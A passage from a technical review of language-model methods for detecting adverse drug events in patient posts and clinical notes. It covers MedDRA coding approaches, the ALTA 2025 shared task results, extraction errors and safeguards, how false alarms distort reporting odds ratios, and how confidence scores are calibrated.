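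Second-hand reports are harder to classify because they describe real events in someone other than the writer, as in "my mum's ankles swelled up on amlodipine". Test sets treat them differently. CADEC's annotators labelled such events as findings, not ADEs, while the 2025 shingles task asked for reactions that the writer had personally experienced (Nwesri, Elbaabaa and Shinbir, 2025, *Enhancing Vaccine Reaction Detection from Social Media Using Optimized Transformer Fine-Tuning*). Relatives might also post about the same reaction from separate accounts, which would inflate the count.

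People often mention the illness that a drug is meant to treat, and a model can mistake it for a side effect. CADEC barely tests for this mistake, because its annotators marked 6,318 ADEs but only 558 diseases and symptoms that were the reason for taking the drug, plus 435 other findings. A program that found all of these phrases and called every one an ADE would have a precision of 86%. GPT-4o's precision on ADEs alone was about the same (87%), so the score can't show whether the model distinguishes the illness from side effects. The distinction matters most for drugs whose side effects resemble the illness, such as an antidepressant that makes someone more anxious.

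Advertisements can mention a drug and a harm without describing a real patient. A drug company's post may list nausea among the risks, and a law firm's may ask whether readers had a stroke while taking the product. Automated accounts can repeat the same text thousands of times. Wang and colleagues kept only one copy of any text that appeared in two forums, which removes exact duplicates but leaves reworded ones.

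Content filters can block some posts. GPT-4 returned a content-restriction error for 987 tweets containing "lean", which is also a name for a codeine drink. Carpenter and colleagues counted all of these tweets as unrelated to opioids, and most of them were. Counting blocked posts as unrelated could do more harm in a search for side effects, because a filter might block a post about suicidal thoughts on a new medicine.

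Performance can also fall when the platform or the drug changes. Twitter posts appear in 78% of the studies that Guellil and colleagues reviewed, and only about 5% of the studies use sources in languages other than English. Carpenter and colleagues chose tweets from September 2022 because it was the last month available before a change of leadership altered the platform. Wegner and colleagues report that tweets in the 2021 SMM4H set average 21 words, while the antidepressant reviews in PsyTAR average nearly seven sentences.

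Posts differ even more between drugs than between platforms. Baroian points out that the posts in CADEC concern only two active ingredients, the painkiller diclofenac and the cholesterol drug in Lipitor. A model fine-tuned on them has been trained on many mentions of muscle pain, but it is unlikely to have learned what users of weight-loss injections mean by "sulphur burps".

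## Coding events into the MedDRA dictionary

A person or program coding adverse events has to choose from tens of thousands of MedDRA terms and assign the same one to "sulphur burps", "burps that taste of eggs" and a doctor's "eructation".

### Five levels

MedDRA's terms run from very specific to very broad. Oracle's *What are the five levels of the MedDRA dictionary?* illustrates this range with the example of a patient who feels queasy.

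| Level | Where "queasy" goes | Terms at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest level term | Feeling queasy | 87,592, of which 9,309 are no longer current |
| Preferred term | Nausea | 26,180 |
| High level term | Nausea and vomiting symptoms | 1,737 |
| High level group term | Gastrointestinal signs and symptoms | 337 |
| System organ class | Gastrointestinal disorders | 27 |

The coder chooses only the lowest level term, and MedDRA's fixed links determine the terms above it. A wrong choice therefore leads to wrong terms at each higher level until the wrong and correct terms share a parent. Some preferred terms belong to more than one organ class, and MedDRA marks one of those classes as primary.

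The organisation that maintains MedDRA releases a new version every 1 March and 1 September. Version 28.1, from September 2025, had 81,143 current lowest level terms, nearly 3,000 more than two years earlier. New terms may be needed between releases. *The role of MedDRA in global pharmacovigilance and public health during COVID-19*, by O’Hare, Ibrahim and Revelle (2025), who all work for the organisation, reports that the release of 1 March 2020 had no terms for COVID-19 and that 68 were added in a special release that April.

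### How a code can hide a signal

Analysts usually look for pairs of a drug and a preferred term that are reported more often than expected, and many screening rules exclude pairs with fewer than three reports. Suppose six patients have the same liver reaction to a new drug. If coders enter two as "Hepatitis", two as "Liver injury" and two as "Drug-induced liver injury", all of which are valid preferred terms, no pair has three reports and the reaction isn't flagged.

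Analysts can avoid this by searching for groups of related terms. MedDRA provides about 230 such groups, called Standardised MedDRA Queries, and the FDA has its own lists. Side-effect lists on product labels have the same problem. According to *Newsletter54 Q2 2026* (2026) from CIOMS, an international body, organisations had grouped label terms so differently that a CIOMS working group published common principles in 2024.

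Miscoding can also create a signal. "Dizziness" and "Vertigo" are separate preferred terms, and patients use the words loosely. If a drug has 10,000 reports of dizziness and 50 of vertigo, and a program codes 1% of the dizziness reports as vertigo, the vertigo count triples to about 150. Grouping at the top level doesn't help, because dizziness belongs to the nervous system class and vertigo to the ear class.

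New MedDRA versions also change the counts. The FDA codes each quarterly release of FAERS in the version current at the time, according to *Characterization of Psychiatric Adverse Events Reported with Levetiracetam in the FDA Adverse*, so a ten-year study can mix about 20 versions. If MedDRA demotes a preferred term to a lowest level term during that period, later reports of the event appear under a different preferred term. Search lists also go out of date. *Automated Generation of Custom MedDRA Queries Using SafeTerm Medical Map* (2025) had to remove obsolete terms from the FDA's lists before using them as an answer key.

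### Asking a model for the term

The simplest way to code an event is to give a generative model the patient's phrase and ask for the preferred term. This probably works well for common complaints such as nausea, which appear often in the training data. But the model generates the term without looking it up, so it can produce a phrase in MedDRA's style that MedDRA does not contain. It can also return a term that has since been retired, and it can't have learned terms added after its training ended.

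In *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset for Assessing the Performance* (2026), a language model extracted adverse events with 95.1% accuracy. Some of the extracted terms did not match any preferred term and needed a further mapping step, which can add errors. The 95.1% covers only extraction, so it does not show how often the final code was right.

A program can look up each of the model's answers in the current dictionary and reject any that are missing. Replacing a rejected answer with the closest spelling is riskier, because "hypotension" and "hypertension" differ by two letters and mean opposite things. A lookup also can't detect a valid term that is wrong for the event.

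### Searching first, then choosing

In the second method, a program converts every MedDRA term into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers. It does the same for the patient's phrase and retrieves the nearest terms. A language model then reads this shortlist with the original sentence and picks a term. If the model can only pick from the shortlist, it can't make up a term. Moving to a new MedDRA version only requires converting the new version's terms.

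*AskGLP1* (Xue, Somani and colleagues, 2026) used this method on Reddit posts and WebMD reviews about semaglutide, tirzepatide and similar drugs for diabetes and weight loss. For each phrase, the search retrieved the 10 closest Lowest Level Terms from MedDRA 29.1, and GPT-6 Luna chose one or none. Annotators who picked from the same 10 terms agreed with the model on 96 of 100 side effects and 89 of 100 reasons for taking the drug.

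A shortlist can also lack the right term. When the researchers counted those cases as errors, accuracy for the reasons fell from 89% to 81%. The 96% for side effects likewise applies only when the shortlist was good enough. Some phrases, such as "food noise" (constant thoughts about eating), have no suitable term, and the system rightly leaves them uncoded.

Unusual phrases need a longer shortlist. Douglas (2025), in *Team MonoLink at the ALTA Shared Task 2025*, measured this with a search of a larger medical thesaurus linked to MedDRA. The right concept was among the top 10 for 83% of ordinary phrases from patient posts, but for only 64% of a set chosen to be longer and rarer. Keeping every candidate, typically about 250 per phrase, raised these figures to 99% and 94%, but left the language model with many more near-synonyms to tell apart.

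### Training a classifier

The third method is to train a model on phrases or reports that people have already coded. The model can assign only the codes it learned in training.

In an early example from 2022, MedStar Health Research Institute and the FDA worked together on coding medication errors. In *Exploring opportunities for AI supported medication error categorization*, Fong, Bonk and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of 18 lowest level terms, using 11,524 FAERS narratives that FDA coders had already marked as medication errors. The classifiers used how often each word appeared in a report and were not language models. Average F1 was 0.88, with a precision of 0.92 and a sensitivity of 0.85.

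The researchers built classifiers only for terms that appeared in at least 1% of the reports, so a rare error would have had none. Even among the included terms, the classifier for "incorrect dose administered", the second most common, missed 29% of its reports. The team concluded that checking codes people had already assigned would be a more feasible first use.

Most MedDRA codes have few or no training examples. The CADEC posts used for training in a 2025 competition cover 570 distinct codes, less than 1% of the 74,359 in the organisers' version of the dictionary.

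### What happens with new phrases

That competition, run by the Australasian Language Technology Association (ALTA), gives the clearest recent comparison of coding systems. *Overview of the 2025 ALTA Shared Task* (Mollá, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes two rounds. In each, teams received a patient's post with the adverse event already marked and had to return a ranked list of MedDRA codes. The development round used 969 phrases from CADEC. The final round used 83 phrases from newly labelled posts, which the organisers chose because their wording differed from anything in CADEC or MedDRA.

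| System | Exact code, development | Exact code, final | Right code in top five, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonoLink (joint winner) | 65.5% | 39.8% | 78.3% |
| NoviceTrio (joint winner) | 77.2% | 34.9% | 67.5% |
| Embedding search alone, with no training on the task | 35.2% | 32.5% | 66.3% |
| trungkiet93 (best in development) | 79.8% | 18.1% | 41.6% |
| Word matching | 28.9% | 12.0% | 13.3% |

The team that led the development round coded only 15 of the 83 new phrases correctly. Of the 74 distinct codes in the final round, 53 had never appeared in the labelled data, compared with 47 of 301 in development. The original training data of some language models may also have included the CADEC labels, which would have helped only in the development round.

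Douglas's MonoLink ran a wide search, then had Gemini 2.5 Pro choose from up to 300 terms, with MedDRA's selection rules in its prompt. The other winner, described in *A Hybrid System for Comprehensive and Consistent Automated MedDRA Coding of Adverse* (Naskar, Chen and colleagues, 2025), used all three methods. It fine-tuned a medical language model to write the term, added text searches, and had three commercial models re-rank the results. Adding the fine-tuned model raised accuracy from 27% to 77% in development. In the final round, the system scored 19% before re-ranking and 35% after. This suggests that much of the training gain came from codes the model had already seen, and that choosing from a shortlist carries over better to new wording.

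With only 83 phrases, the 95% confidence interval for MonoLink's 39.8% runs from about 30% to 51%. Neither winner was significantly better than the embedding search alone.

These phrases were unusually hard, so the winners would probably do better on routine reports.

### Problems with the answer key

Some CADEC labels are plainly wrong. Douglas found "General weakness in my calves" coded as flatulence and "mood swings" coded as pain in the fingers, and corrected 99 of the 5,049 labels. When Douglas removed retired terms from the candidates, as MedDRA's rules require, the system found fewer of the reference answers, so some CADEC labels probably use terms that MedDRA has since retired.

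A different weakness of the new labels is that they may favour one of the baselines. To help annotators search the large dictionary, the organisers showed them suggestions from three search systems, which a language model had filtered. One of the three was the embedding search later used as a baseline. Annotators could choose other terms, but if they tended to accept suggested codes, the baseline's score is too high.

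### One phrase, two codes

"Fainted and broke my wrist" needs one code for the faint and another for the fracture. A system that returns a single term per phrase will miss one of them, and the score won't reflect the omission if the scoring also allows only one term.

The ALTA task required one code per phrase, and the organisers left out events whose words were not adjacent because these often combine several concepts. In "pain in my knees and hands", for example, the words for the second event are "pain" and "hands". AskGLP1 also assigns at most one term to each phrase, so it depends on the extraction step to split such phrases first.

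### Exact terms and broader levels

The competition scored systems on the exact code, usually a lowest level term, and many of these terms differ only in wording. Naskar and colleagues had trouble choosing between "Night sweats" and "Night sweat", which almost certainly map to the same preferred term. In one of Douglas's examples, six of the system's top 10 candidates were versions of urinary retention. A safety database that counts preferred terms would treat many of these mismatches as correct.

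MonoLink got at least 39.8% of the preferred terms right, since accuracy at the preferred term level can't be lower than accuracy at the exact code. Its true accuracy could be much higher. Neither the organisers nor the two winning teams report scores at the preferred term level or above, although rescoring would take only a lookup in MedDRA's files.

A test with a different dictionary gives a rough idea of how well models code into broader categories. *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (de Almeida, de Camargo et al., 2025) tested 33 models on 437 Brazilian Portuguese clinical expressions. For each expression, the models chose a code from a search engine's shortlist. The codes came from ICPC-2, a primary care classification with roughly 700 codes, which makes it coarser than MedDRA's high level terms. Ten models had an F1 above 0.85, and 28 were above 0.8. The language and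 wording also differed from ALTA's, so the smaller number of codes explains only part of the gap in scores.

### How well human coders agree

There is very little to compare these scores with. In *Adverse events affecting recovery from seasonal influenza vaccination in the hypertensive population*, two trained coders assigned high level terms to events from VAERS and reached a kappa of 0.85. They started from preferred terms already in the database, and MedDRA links each one to a high level term. Their task was much easier than reading a patient's own words and choosing among 80,000 terms.

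Nobody knows how often two professional coders would pick the same lowest level term for the ALTA phrases. Xue and colleagues' study measured the annotators' agreement with GPT-6 Luna, not with each other. If two coders agreed on 50% of the phrases, a score of 39.8% would be respectable. Having two coders separately code a few hundred phrases and comparing their choices at each of MedDRA's five levels would settle the question.

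### Why the same system can score 18% or 89%

Common events can make a coding system look far better than it is. *CTG-DB* (2026) describes a database that maps adverse events from ClinicalTrials.gov to MedDRA. Exact matching of the reported text to MedDRA terms covered 18% of the distinct entries, but 89% when each entry was weighted by the number of participants affected. Headache and nausea appear in many trials under their standard names. Unmatched entries include misspellings and terms with a severity grade attached, such as "Nausea G1", but a new kind of harm is also likely to be described in unfamiliar words.

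In the ALTA data, 35.3% of the validation phrases also appeared word for word in the training set, so a program that copied labels from the training set could code about a third of them.

Scores are also higher when a model gets credit for listing the right code among its top choices. MonoLink's score rises from 39.8% to 78.3% for the top five and 85.5% for the top 10. The higher scores are relevant if a person chooses the final code from the list, but not if the program enters the first code automatically.

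Many coding scores also cover only events that have already been found. The ALTA teams received the marked phrase, so their scores don't reflect the events a real system would have missed. If a system finds 60% of the events and codes 90% of those correctly, its coding accuracy is 90%, but only 54% of all the events end up with the right code.

### Three steps that are each 90% right

Suppose a set of reports contains 1,000 events, and a program is 90% right at each of three steps: finding the event, linking it to the drug and coding it. If errors at the different steps are independent:

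1. The program finds 900 events.
2. It links 810 of those to the right drug.
3. It codes 729 of those correctly.

About 73% of the events are fully correct (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729), and 271 are missing or wrong in some way. To get 90% fully correct, the program would need to be about 96.5% accurate at each step.

The errors may not be independent. If the same badly written sentences cause trouble at every step, up to 90% of events could be fully correct. If each event goes wrong at no more than one step, the figure is 70%. When researchers measure each step only on events that the previous steps handled correctly, multiplying the steps' accuracies gives the exact share, whether or not the errors are independent.

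AskGLP1, which used a model from 2026, allows a rough version of this calculation. Its first filter, which looks for Reddit posts that describe a personal experience with a drug, had a sensitivity of 0.69. Extraction, which includes linking the side effect to the drug, had a sensitivity of 0.78. Multiplying these by the 96% for coding gives 0.69 × 0.78 × 0.96, so about 52% of the side effects would end up in the database under the right term. Precision was higher. Of the extracted side effects, 88% were real, so about 84% would be both real and correctly coded. The 52% excludes side effects in posts with 40 or fewer distinct content words, which the researchers removed at the start.

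## Invented events, wrong links and the defences against them

AskGLP1's precision of 88% means that about one in eight of the side effects it extracted was wrong. The figure doesn't show what kinds of mistakes these were, which matters because a safeguard against one kind may not stop another.

An invented clinic note reads, "Itching from allopurinol, started last month for gout. Amlodipine for high blood pressure, no ankle swelling. Told to stop allopurinol if severe rash." The only adverse drug event in the note is itching from allopurinol. A model could make four kinds of error here.

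| Error | Wrong answer | What the note supports |
|---|---|---|
| Invented event | Allopurinol: nausea | The note does not mention nausea |
| Event that was denied, feared or historical | Amlodipine: ankle swelling; allopurinol: severe rash | The doctor ruled out the first and only warned about the second |
| Treated illness taken for a side effect | Allopurinol: gout | Gout is the reason for the drug |
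| Wrong link | Amlodipine: itching | The doctor blamed allopurinol |

None of these answers would look odd to a reviewer who had not read the note, because nausea, severe rash and gout attacks are all known effects of allopurinol, and amlodipine often makes the ankles swell.

Papers often call several of these errors "hallucination". *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) describes a common division of hallucinations into output that contradicts the source and output that adds to it. Reporting ankle swelling contradicts the note and reporting nausea adds to it, but a wrong link does not fit neatly into either group. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) uses one yes-or-no label for made-up facts, unsupported conclusions about cause and medically false statements. An answer passes only if the text supports it and it is medically sound, so an answer that faithfully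 extracts a doctor's mistaken suspicion fails, although a safety database is supposed to record what the doctor suspected.

### How common each error is

Strong models seem to invent few events when they read one note at a time. In the test by Ludwig and colleagues, reviewers judged 54 of o1's 55 events valid. *CliniCIRCA* (2026), which describes a system for building timelines from mental health records, reports that the model was largely faithful to the notes apart from its time labels. The model's main remaining fault was turning hedged wording into firm statements. A model with this fault could record "rash, ?amoxicillin" as a rash caused by amoxicillin, and an assessor would not know that the doctor was unsure.

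Smaller and older models have done much worse. Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*, fine-tuned mT5-XL to turn Japanese case reports into English narratives. Drug safety experts reviewed 210 of these and found safety information that was not in the source in 102 (49%), though in 48 of those the additions were small and harmless. They judged only 73 (35%) clinically accurate. Translation gives a model more chances to add things than extraction does, so these rates don't apply directly to extraction.

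Misreading real text was a bigger problem in the Chinese hospital notes that Ma and colleagues studied. They tested DeepSeek-V3, ERNIE 3.5 and GPT-4o on 2,510 notes, about half of which contained an ADE. All three models got the same 15 notes wrong. They missed the event in three and reported a false one in 12:

- In five notes, the doctor was trying to prevent harm or warning about it. One doctor stopped amikacin, an antibiotic, after seven days to protect the patient's kidneys.
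- In three, the patient had itching or high potassium after a transfusion, and the annotators did not count blood products as drugs.
- In two, the symptom belonged to the patient's illness. One patient had raised liver enzymes, and the doctor gave an injection to protect the liver.
- One was an old liver injury.
- One was low blood sugar in a patient on insulin. The annotators thought the evidence against insulin was too thin. That label is debatable, because insulin often lowers blood sugar too far and the doctor had responded by cutting the dose.

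All 12 false events came from text in the notes, so none was invented outright. Ma and colleagues also picked 100 notes with difficult wording, such as denied events, abbreviations and past reactions. DeepSeek-V3's precision on these was 0.92, so about 8% of the notes it flagged had no ADE.

Few studies count how often a model mistakes the illness being treated for a side effect, and CADEC contains too few treated illnesses to measure this well.

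Wrong links are probably more common than invented events, and Bejan and colleagues also found that their models had the most trouble with causation. In Ma and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-V3 picked out the right sentence but got a drug or reaction wrong, or left one out, in 376 of the 1,228 notes with an ADE (31%). About 41% of these discrepancies were missing reactions, and others were wrong drugs. In one note the model named glutathione and magnesium isoglycyrrhizinate as the cause. Doctors in China give both to protect the liver, so the model had probably mistaken the treatment for a liver injury for its cause.

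The main score in that study hides such errors because it counts a note as correct if a single drug or reaction overlaps with the labels. By that measure, DeepSeek-V3 found 95% of the notes with an ADE, but it matched every sentence, drug and reaction in only 55%.

### Side effects that the model expects

A generative model favours words that are likely given the prompt and its training. Medical text often mentions allopurinol and severe rash together, so when the model lists reactions for a patient on allopurinol, "rash" is a likely word even if the note does not contain it.

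Language models hold knowledge of adverse drug reactions. Kim and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Berkowitz and colleagues that looked for this knowledge in a model's internal states and reported an AUROC above 0.90. AUROC is the chance that a method scores a random true case above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

Recent work also suggests that models answer from this knowledge when they have no other evidence. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Confident but unsupported*, asked five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to rate the liver risk of 47 drugs. The team's own search had found no direct evidence for 38 of them. Given only the drug's name, the models declined to rate between 5% and 33% of those 38. When the team gave them the search results and told them to decline if there was no direct evidence, they declined every time.

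Current models can therefore stay within supplied evidence when given an explicit rule. This is weaker evidence about extraction, though, because the questions concerned drugs rather than patients. The prompt also gave the number of direct studies for each drug, so the models did not have to work out that evidence was missing, as they would with a clinic note, which has no such count of its events.

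Changing the drug names in real notes would directly test whether a model reports events it learned in training rather than events in the note. Suppose a model reports ankle swelling from a note that mentions amlodipine but no swelling. If it stops when a made-up name replaces amlodipine, the swelling came from its training. The same swap in notes that do record swelling would show whether familiarity with the drug also helps the model find real events. There seem to be no published tests of this kind for ADE extraction.

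A model could also miss events because its training text makes them seem unlikely. It may leave out a reaction that nobody has connected with the drug before, or link it to a more familiar cause. Drug safety staff most want to find these new reactions.

### Asking for the exact words

The simplest defence is to make the model copy the words that support each event. An ordinary program then searches the note for those words and rejects the event if they are missing. This check would reject the nausea in the allopurinol example.

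The separate effect of requiring a source sentence is hard to measure from the published studies. Ma and colleagues required one in every prompt they tested, so they have no comparison without it. Searching the note for the source sentence would not have caught any of the 12 shared false alarms, because the sentence was in the note each time.

If the model quotes only "ankle swelling", the search succeeds, but a reviewer can't see that the doctor wrote "no ankle swelling". Storing the whole sentence avoids this. Models also sometimes correct spelling as they copy, which would make a strict search reject a real event. No version of this check can recover an event that the model never listed.

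### A second model as critic

A second model can check the first model's answer against the note and reject anything the note does not support. Unlike a text search, it can take account of words like "no" and "warned". The judge in Gallifant and colleagues' system did a similar job, although some of the gain they measured may come from running the model three times rather than from the judge.

A critic model helps only where its mistakes differ from those of the first model, and Ma and colleagues' results suggest that different models often make the same mistakes. Depending on the prompt, each of the three models they tested falsely flagged roughly 15 to 60 of the 1,282 notes without an ADE. If the errors were independent, the expected number of notes falsely flagged by all three would be far below one, but there were 12. The models come from three different companies, so choosing a critic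 from another company does not ensure that its errors are independent.

A strict critic will also remove some real events. Nobody will notice unless the system keeps a list of what it rejected and someone reads a sample.

### Prompts that ask a model to correct itself

Error-correction prompting means instructing the model to find and fix mistakes in its own extraction. Zhang and Liao (2025) used it with GPT-4 and got an F1 of 0.921 for marking adverse reactions in benchmark texts.

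With that F1, anywhere from 0% to 15% of the marked reactions could be false. Kim and colleagues could not extract a sample size or confidence interval, and they found no test outside the benchmarks. The task was only to mark reactions, so the score does not measure how well they were linked to drugs.

An older approach is to study the model's mistakes and write corrections into the prompt. *Improving Large Language Models for Clinical Named Entity Recognition via Prompt Engineering* (2024) did this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, partly on VAERS reports of nervous system events. These corrections can target a known source of error, such as warnings to patients, but longer prompts are not always better. On CADEC, Baroian's short prompt was more precise than the one with many instructions.

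Self-correction gives the model no new information, so a model that misread "told to stop allopurinol if severe rash" may well misread it again. It may also change a right answer into a wrong one.

### Adding reference material to the prompt

Retrieval means searching a collection of texts, such as drug references, for relevant passages and adding them to the prompt. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* tested this on a related task, checking prescriptions for problems. Without retrieval, the model made unsupported findings in 42 of 213 prescriptions (19.7%), such as drug interactions that the package insert does not list. With information from package inserts, the number fell to 10 (4.7%). Eight of those 10 involved interactions, mostly in prescriptions for more than two drugs.

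A package insert can be used to check whether a dose is correct, but not whether a patient had a rash. Giving a model a list of known side effects might even make ADE extraction worse, because the model could report listed events that the text doesn't mention.

Ma and colleagues instead built a system that retrieves earlier cases. It splits each note into overlapping three-sentence passages, searches a collection built from 5,144 labelled notes, and adds the five most similar cases to the prompt with their correct answers. They compared this with a plain instruction and with written rules about what does not count, such as old reactions and drugs given as a precaution. The table gives DeepSeek-V3's results on unfiltered notes as counts per 1,000, of which about 46 contained an ADE.

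| Prompt | Notes with an ADE found (of 46) | Notes falsely flagged (of 954) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 39 | 38 | 51% |
| Written rules | 42 | 15 | 74% |
| Written rules and five similar cases | 43 | 17 | 72% |

The written rules removed more than half of the false alarms. Adding similar cases removed no more, but it helped the model find slightly more events. The gain was much larger for GPT-4o on the 2,510-note test set, where adding similar cases raised sensitivity from 0.70 with rules alone to 0.92.

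These results may not hold at other hospitals, because the similar cases came from the same pool of notes as the test notes. The 4.6% share of notes with an ADE is also hard to reconcile with the team's labelled sets, which came from the same pool of about 20,000 notes and include at least 5,000 notes with an ADE. If the true share is higher, precision would be higher too. Retrieving similar cases should help least with a new reaction, because the collection would not contain one.

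### Three checks around a translation model

Hakim and colleagues built three safeguards for their Japanese case reports.

The first is a document check, meant to keep out texts that are not case reports. It converts each document into numbers and measures how far it lies from the case reports in the training data. The team tested it with 25 unsuitable documents, including 14 Wikipedia articles and seven fake case reports. The AUROC was 0.80, so an unsuitable document looked more unusual than a genuine report about four times out of five. The check does not examine the translation, and it might set aside a genuine report because the reaction is very unusual.

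The second is a term check. A program looks for drug names and MedDRA terms in both the source and the translation, and sends the case for correction if a term appears in only one. In a random sample of 20 cases, the check caught every drug name that the model had made up. It does not recognise misspelled names, so it missed some errors when the translation also contained the correct spelling. Twenty cases is a small sample for a check that Hakim and colleagues want to use to make certain errors impossible.

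The term check worked less well for adverse events than for drugs. Even in human translations, many cases had a large share of event terms with no match, perhaps because people describe symptoms in ordinary words. A strict rule for events would therefore block many correct reports. The check also can't detect a wrong link or a denied event, because the drug and the event both appear in the source.

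Hakim and colleagues argue for removing invented terms before a reviewer sees them, even if the reviewer would have corrected them. A reviewer who deletes an invented "liver failure" might later remember it as part of the case.

The third safeguard highlights words the model was uncertain about so that reviewers can concentrate on them. However, translations that the experts judged accurate had higher average uncertainty than inaccurate ones, so a reviewer who started with the most uncertain translations would have spent time on the better ones.

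### What false events do to a safety signal

Analysts often look for signals with the reporting odds ratio. It compares the odds of an event in reports about one drug with the odds in reports about all other drugs. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reports about drug A mention liver injury, as do 1,000 of 100,000 reports about other drugs:

(50 ÷ 950) ÷ (1,000 ÷ 99,000) = 5.2

Drug B has 20 reports of liver injury in 1,000, for a true ratio of 2.0. Drug C has 10 in 1,000, the same rate as other drugs, so its true ratio is 1.0. In the table, a model with a sensitivity of 0.80 reads all the reports. The false alarm rate is the share of reports without liver injury from which the model wrongly extracts it.

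| Drug | True ratio | False alarms, this drug | False alarms, other drugs | Measured ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.2 | 0% | 0% | 5.2 | 3.7 to 7.1 |
| A | 5.2 | 2% | 2% | 2.2 | 1.7 to 2.9 |
| B | 2.0 | 2% | 2% | 1.3 | 0.9 to 1.8 |
| C | 1.0 | 5% | 2% | 2.1 | 1.6 to 2.8 |

Missing a fifth of the events barely changes the ratio, because the model misses the same share for every drug. False alarms distort it far more. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the model flags 2,780 reports about other drugs, 1,980 of them falsely, and drug A's ratio falls by more than half.

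Many screening rules flag a drug when the lower end of the confidence interval is above 1. Such a rule would miss drug B's real excess and wrongly flag drug C, which ends up looking almost identical to drug A.

Drug C's higher false alarm rate could easily arise in practice. Its label might warn of liver injury, making the model more likely to report it, or doctors might monitor the liver and write "no sign of liver injury" in many reports.

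False alarms distort the reporting ratio most for rare events. If an event appears in 5 of 1,000 reports about a drug and 10 of 100,000 reports about others, the true ratio is about 50. If the model has the same sensitivity and a 2% false alarm rate for every drug, the measured ratio is 1.2.

A 2% false positive rate is high for a single named event. Kim and colleagues distinguish this rate from the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong. Ma and colleagues' retrieval prompt had a false positive rate of 1.8% and a false discovery rate of 28%. That 1.8% covers every kind of ADE, so the rate for liver injury alone would normally be much lower. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, drug A's ratio is 4.7, but the rare event's ratio still falls from 50 to 4.6. A model that adds side effects usually associated with a drug would concentrate its false alarms on particular drug-event pairs,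 and for those pairs 2% or even 5% is more plausible.

Staff can find out that drug C's signal is false by reading the flagged reports, because about 50 of the 58 do not describe a liver injury. Drug B never triggers a review, so nobody has a reason to read its reports.

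## Confidence scores, thresholds and checks on unflagged text

Some systems attach a confidence score to each answer so that reviewers who can't check everything can focus on the answers most likely to be wrong. The scores are well calibrated if about 90% of the answers with a confidence of 90% are correct, about 60% of those with a confidence of 60% are correct, and so on.

Even perfectly calibrated confidence scores cover only the events that a model reports, so a drug safety team also has to read some of the unflagged text to check for events the model missed.

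### Measuring calibration

Suppose people have checked 1,000 extracted events and sorted them by the model's confidence.

| Confidence | Events | Real | Share real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 540 | 90% | 5 points |
| 85% | 200 | 150 | 75% | 10 points |
| 70% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 10 points |
| 55% | 100 | 50 | 50% | 5 points |

The model is overconfident at every level. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of events at each level:

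ECE = sum of (events at this level ÷ all events) × |share real − confidence|

Here it is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.065. In real data almost every event has a slightly different confidence, so researchers group events into bands and use each band's average confidence.

The Brier score compares confidence with outcome event by event. The outcome is 1 if the event is real and 0 if it is not:

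Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

A perfect score is 0, and this model scores 0.145.

A model can have a good ECE even when its confidence scores don't help reviewers decide which events to read first. For example, 800 of the 1,000 events are real, so a model that gave every event a confidence of 80% would have an ECE of 0, even though all the events would have the same score. *Enhancing Healthcare LLM Trust with Atypical Presentations Recalibration* (2024), which tested models on medical exam questions, also reports AUROC because it shows whether right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones.

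ECE is also misleading for rare codes. If a code applies to 5 reports in 1,000 and a model always gives it a confidence of 0, the ECE is only 0.005, although the model misses all five. *MADE* (Agarwal, Wenzel and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the cancer-note dataset of the same name, tested models on coding FDA reports about medical devices. Many of the less common codes had an ECE below 1% even though the models often missed them. *MADE* therefore calculated ECE only over the reports to which a code really applied, which would give the worst possible value, 1, in the example above.

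### Four sources of a confidence score

Generative models write one token at a time and compute a probability for each. *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (Shrestha and Kim, 2026) combines these probabilities into one score per phrase by taking their geometric mean. If a model writes a drug name in two tokens with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.10, the score is 0.31. An ordinary average would be 0.55, so the geometric mean is better at exposing a single low-probability token.

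Token probabilities reflect the choice of words as well as the facts. If a model splits its probability between "cough" and "dry cough", its answer gets a low score even though either would be acceptable. A reaction that the doctor ruled out can get a high score if the model copies it from the text. Some companies don't release the probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues could get them for GPT-4.1 but not for GPT-5.

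*Unlocking Historical Clinical Trial Data with ALIGN* (2024) describes a way to avoid the wording problem in medical coding. The program presents a shortlist of codes as a multiple-choice question, so the model answers with a single letter, and records the probability of each letter. It calculates the entropy of these probabilities, which is highest when the options are equally likely, and passes high-entropy cases to a person. With two options, entropy is 1 bit when the probabilities are 50% and 50%, and 0.47 bits when they are 90% and 10%. With MedDRA, near-identical terms such as "Night sweat" and "Night sweats" could split the probability and send an easy case to a person. Adding up the probabilities of terms that share a preferred term would prevent this.

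Asking the model for a percentage is the simplest way to get a confidence score, and it works with any model. In *Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology* (2025), every model's stated confidence was higher than its accuracy. Stated confidence also stayed about the same as the questions got harder and accuracy fell, which makes it a poor guide to which answers need checking.

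Another option is to run the model ten times and count how many runs extract each event. This takes ten times as much compute and detects only errors that vary between runs.

Developers can train a classifier on labelled examples and use the probability it gives for each label as a confidence score. These probabilities depend on how common adverse drug events were in the training examples.

Agarwal and colleagues compared all four approaches on 10,288 device reports from July 2024 to June 2025, with 1,154 possible codes. They removed the answers with the lowest confidence first and measured how much performance improved on the rest. Generative models fine-tuned for the task gave the most reliable confidence scores, and small fine-tuned classifiers came close. Large reasoning models gave weak confidence scores, although GPT-5 was the most accurate model on the rarest codes. Stated confidence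 was not a reliable guide. Nobody has formally measured how consistently FDA staff assign these codes, which is a weakness of the answer key.

### The doctor's certainty is something else

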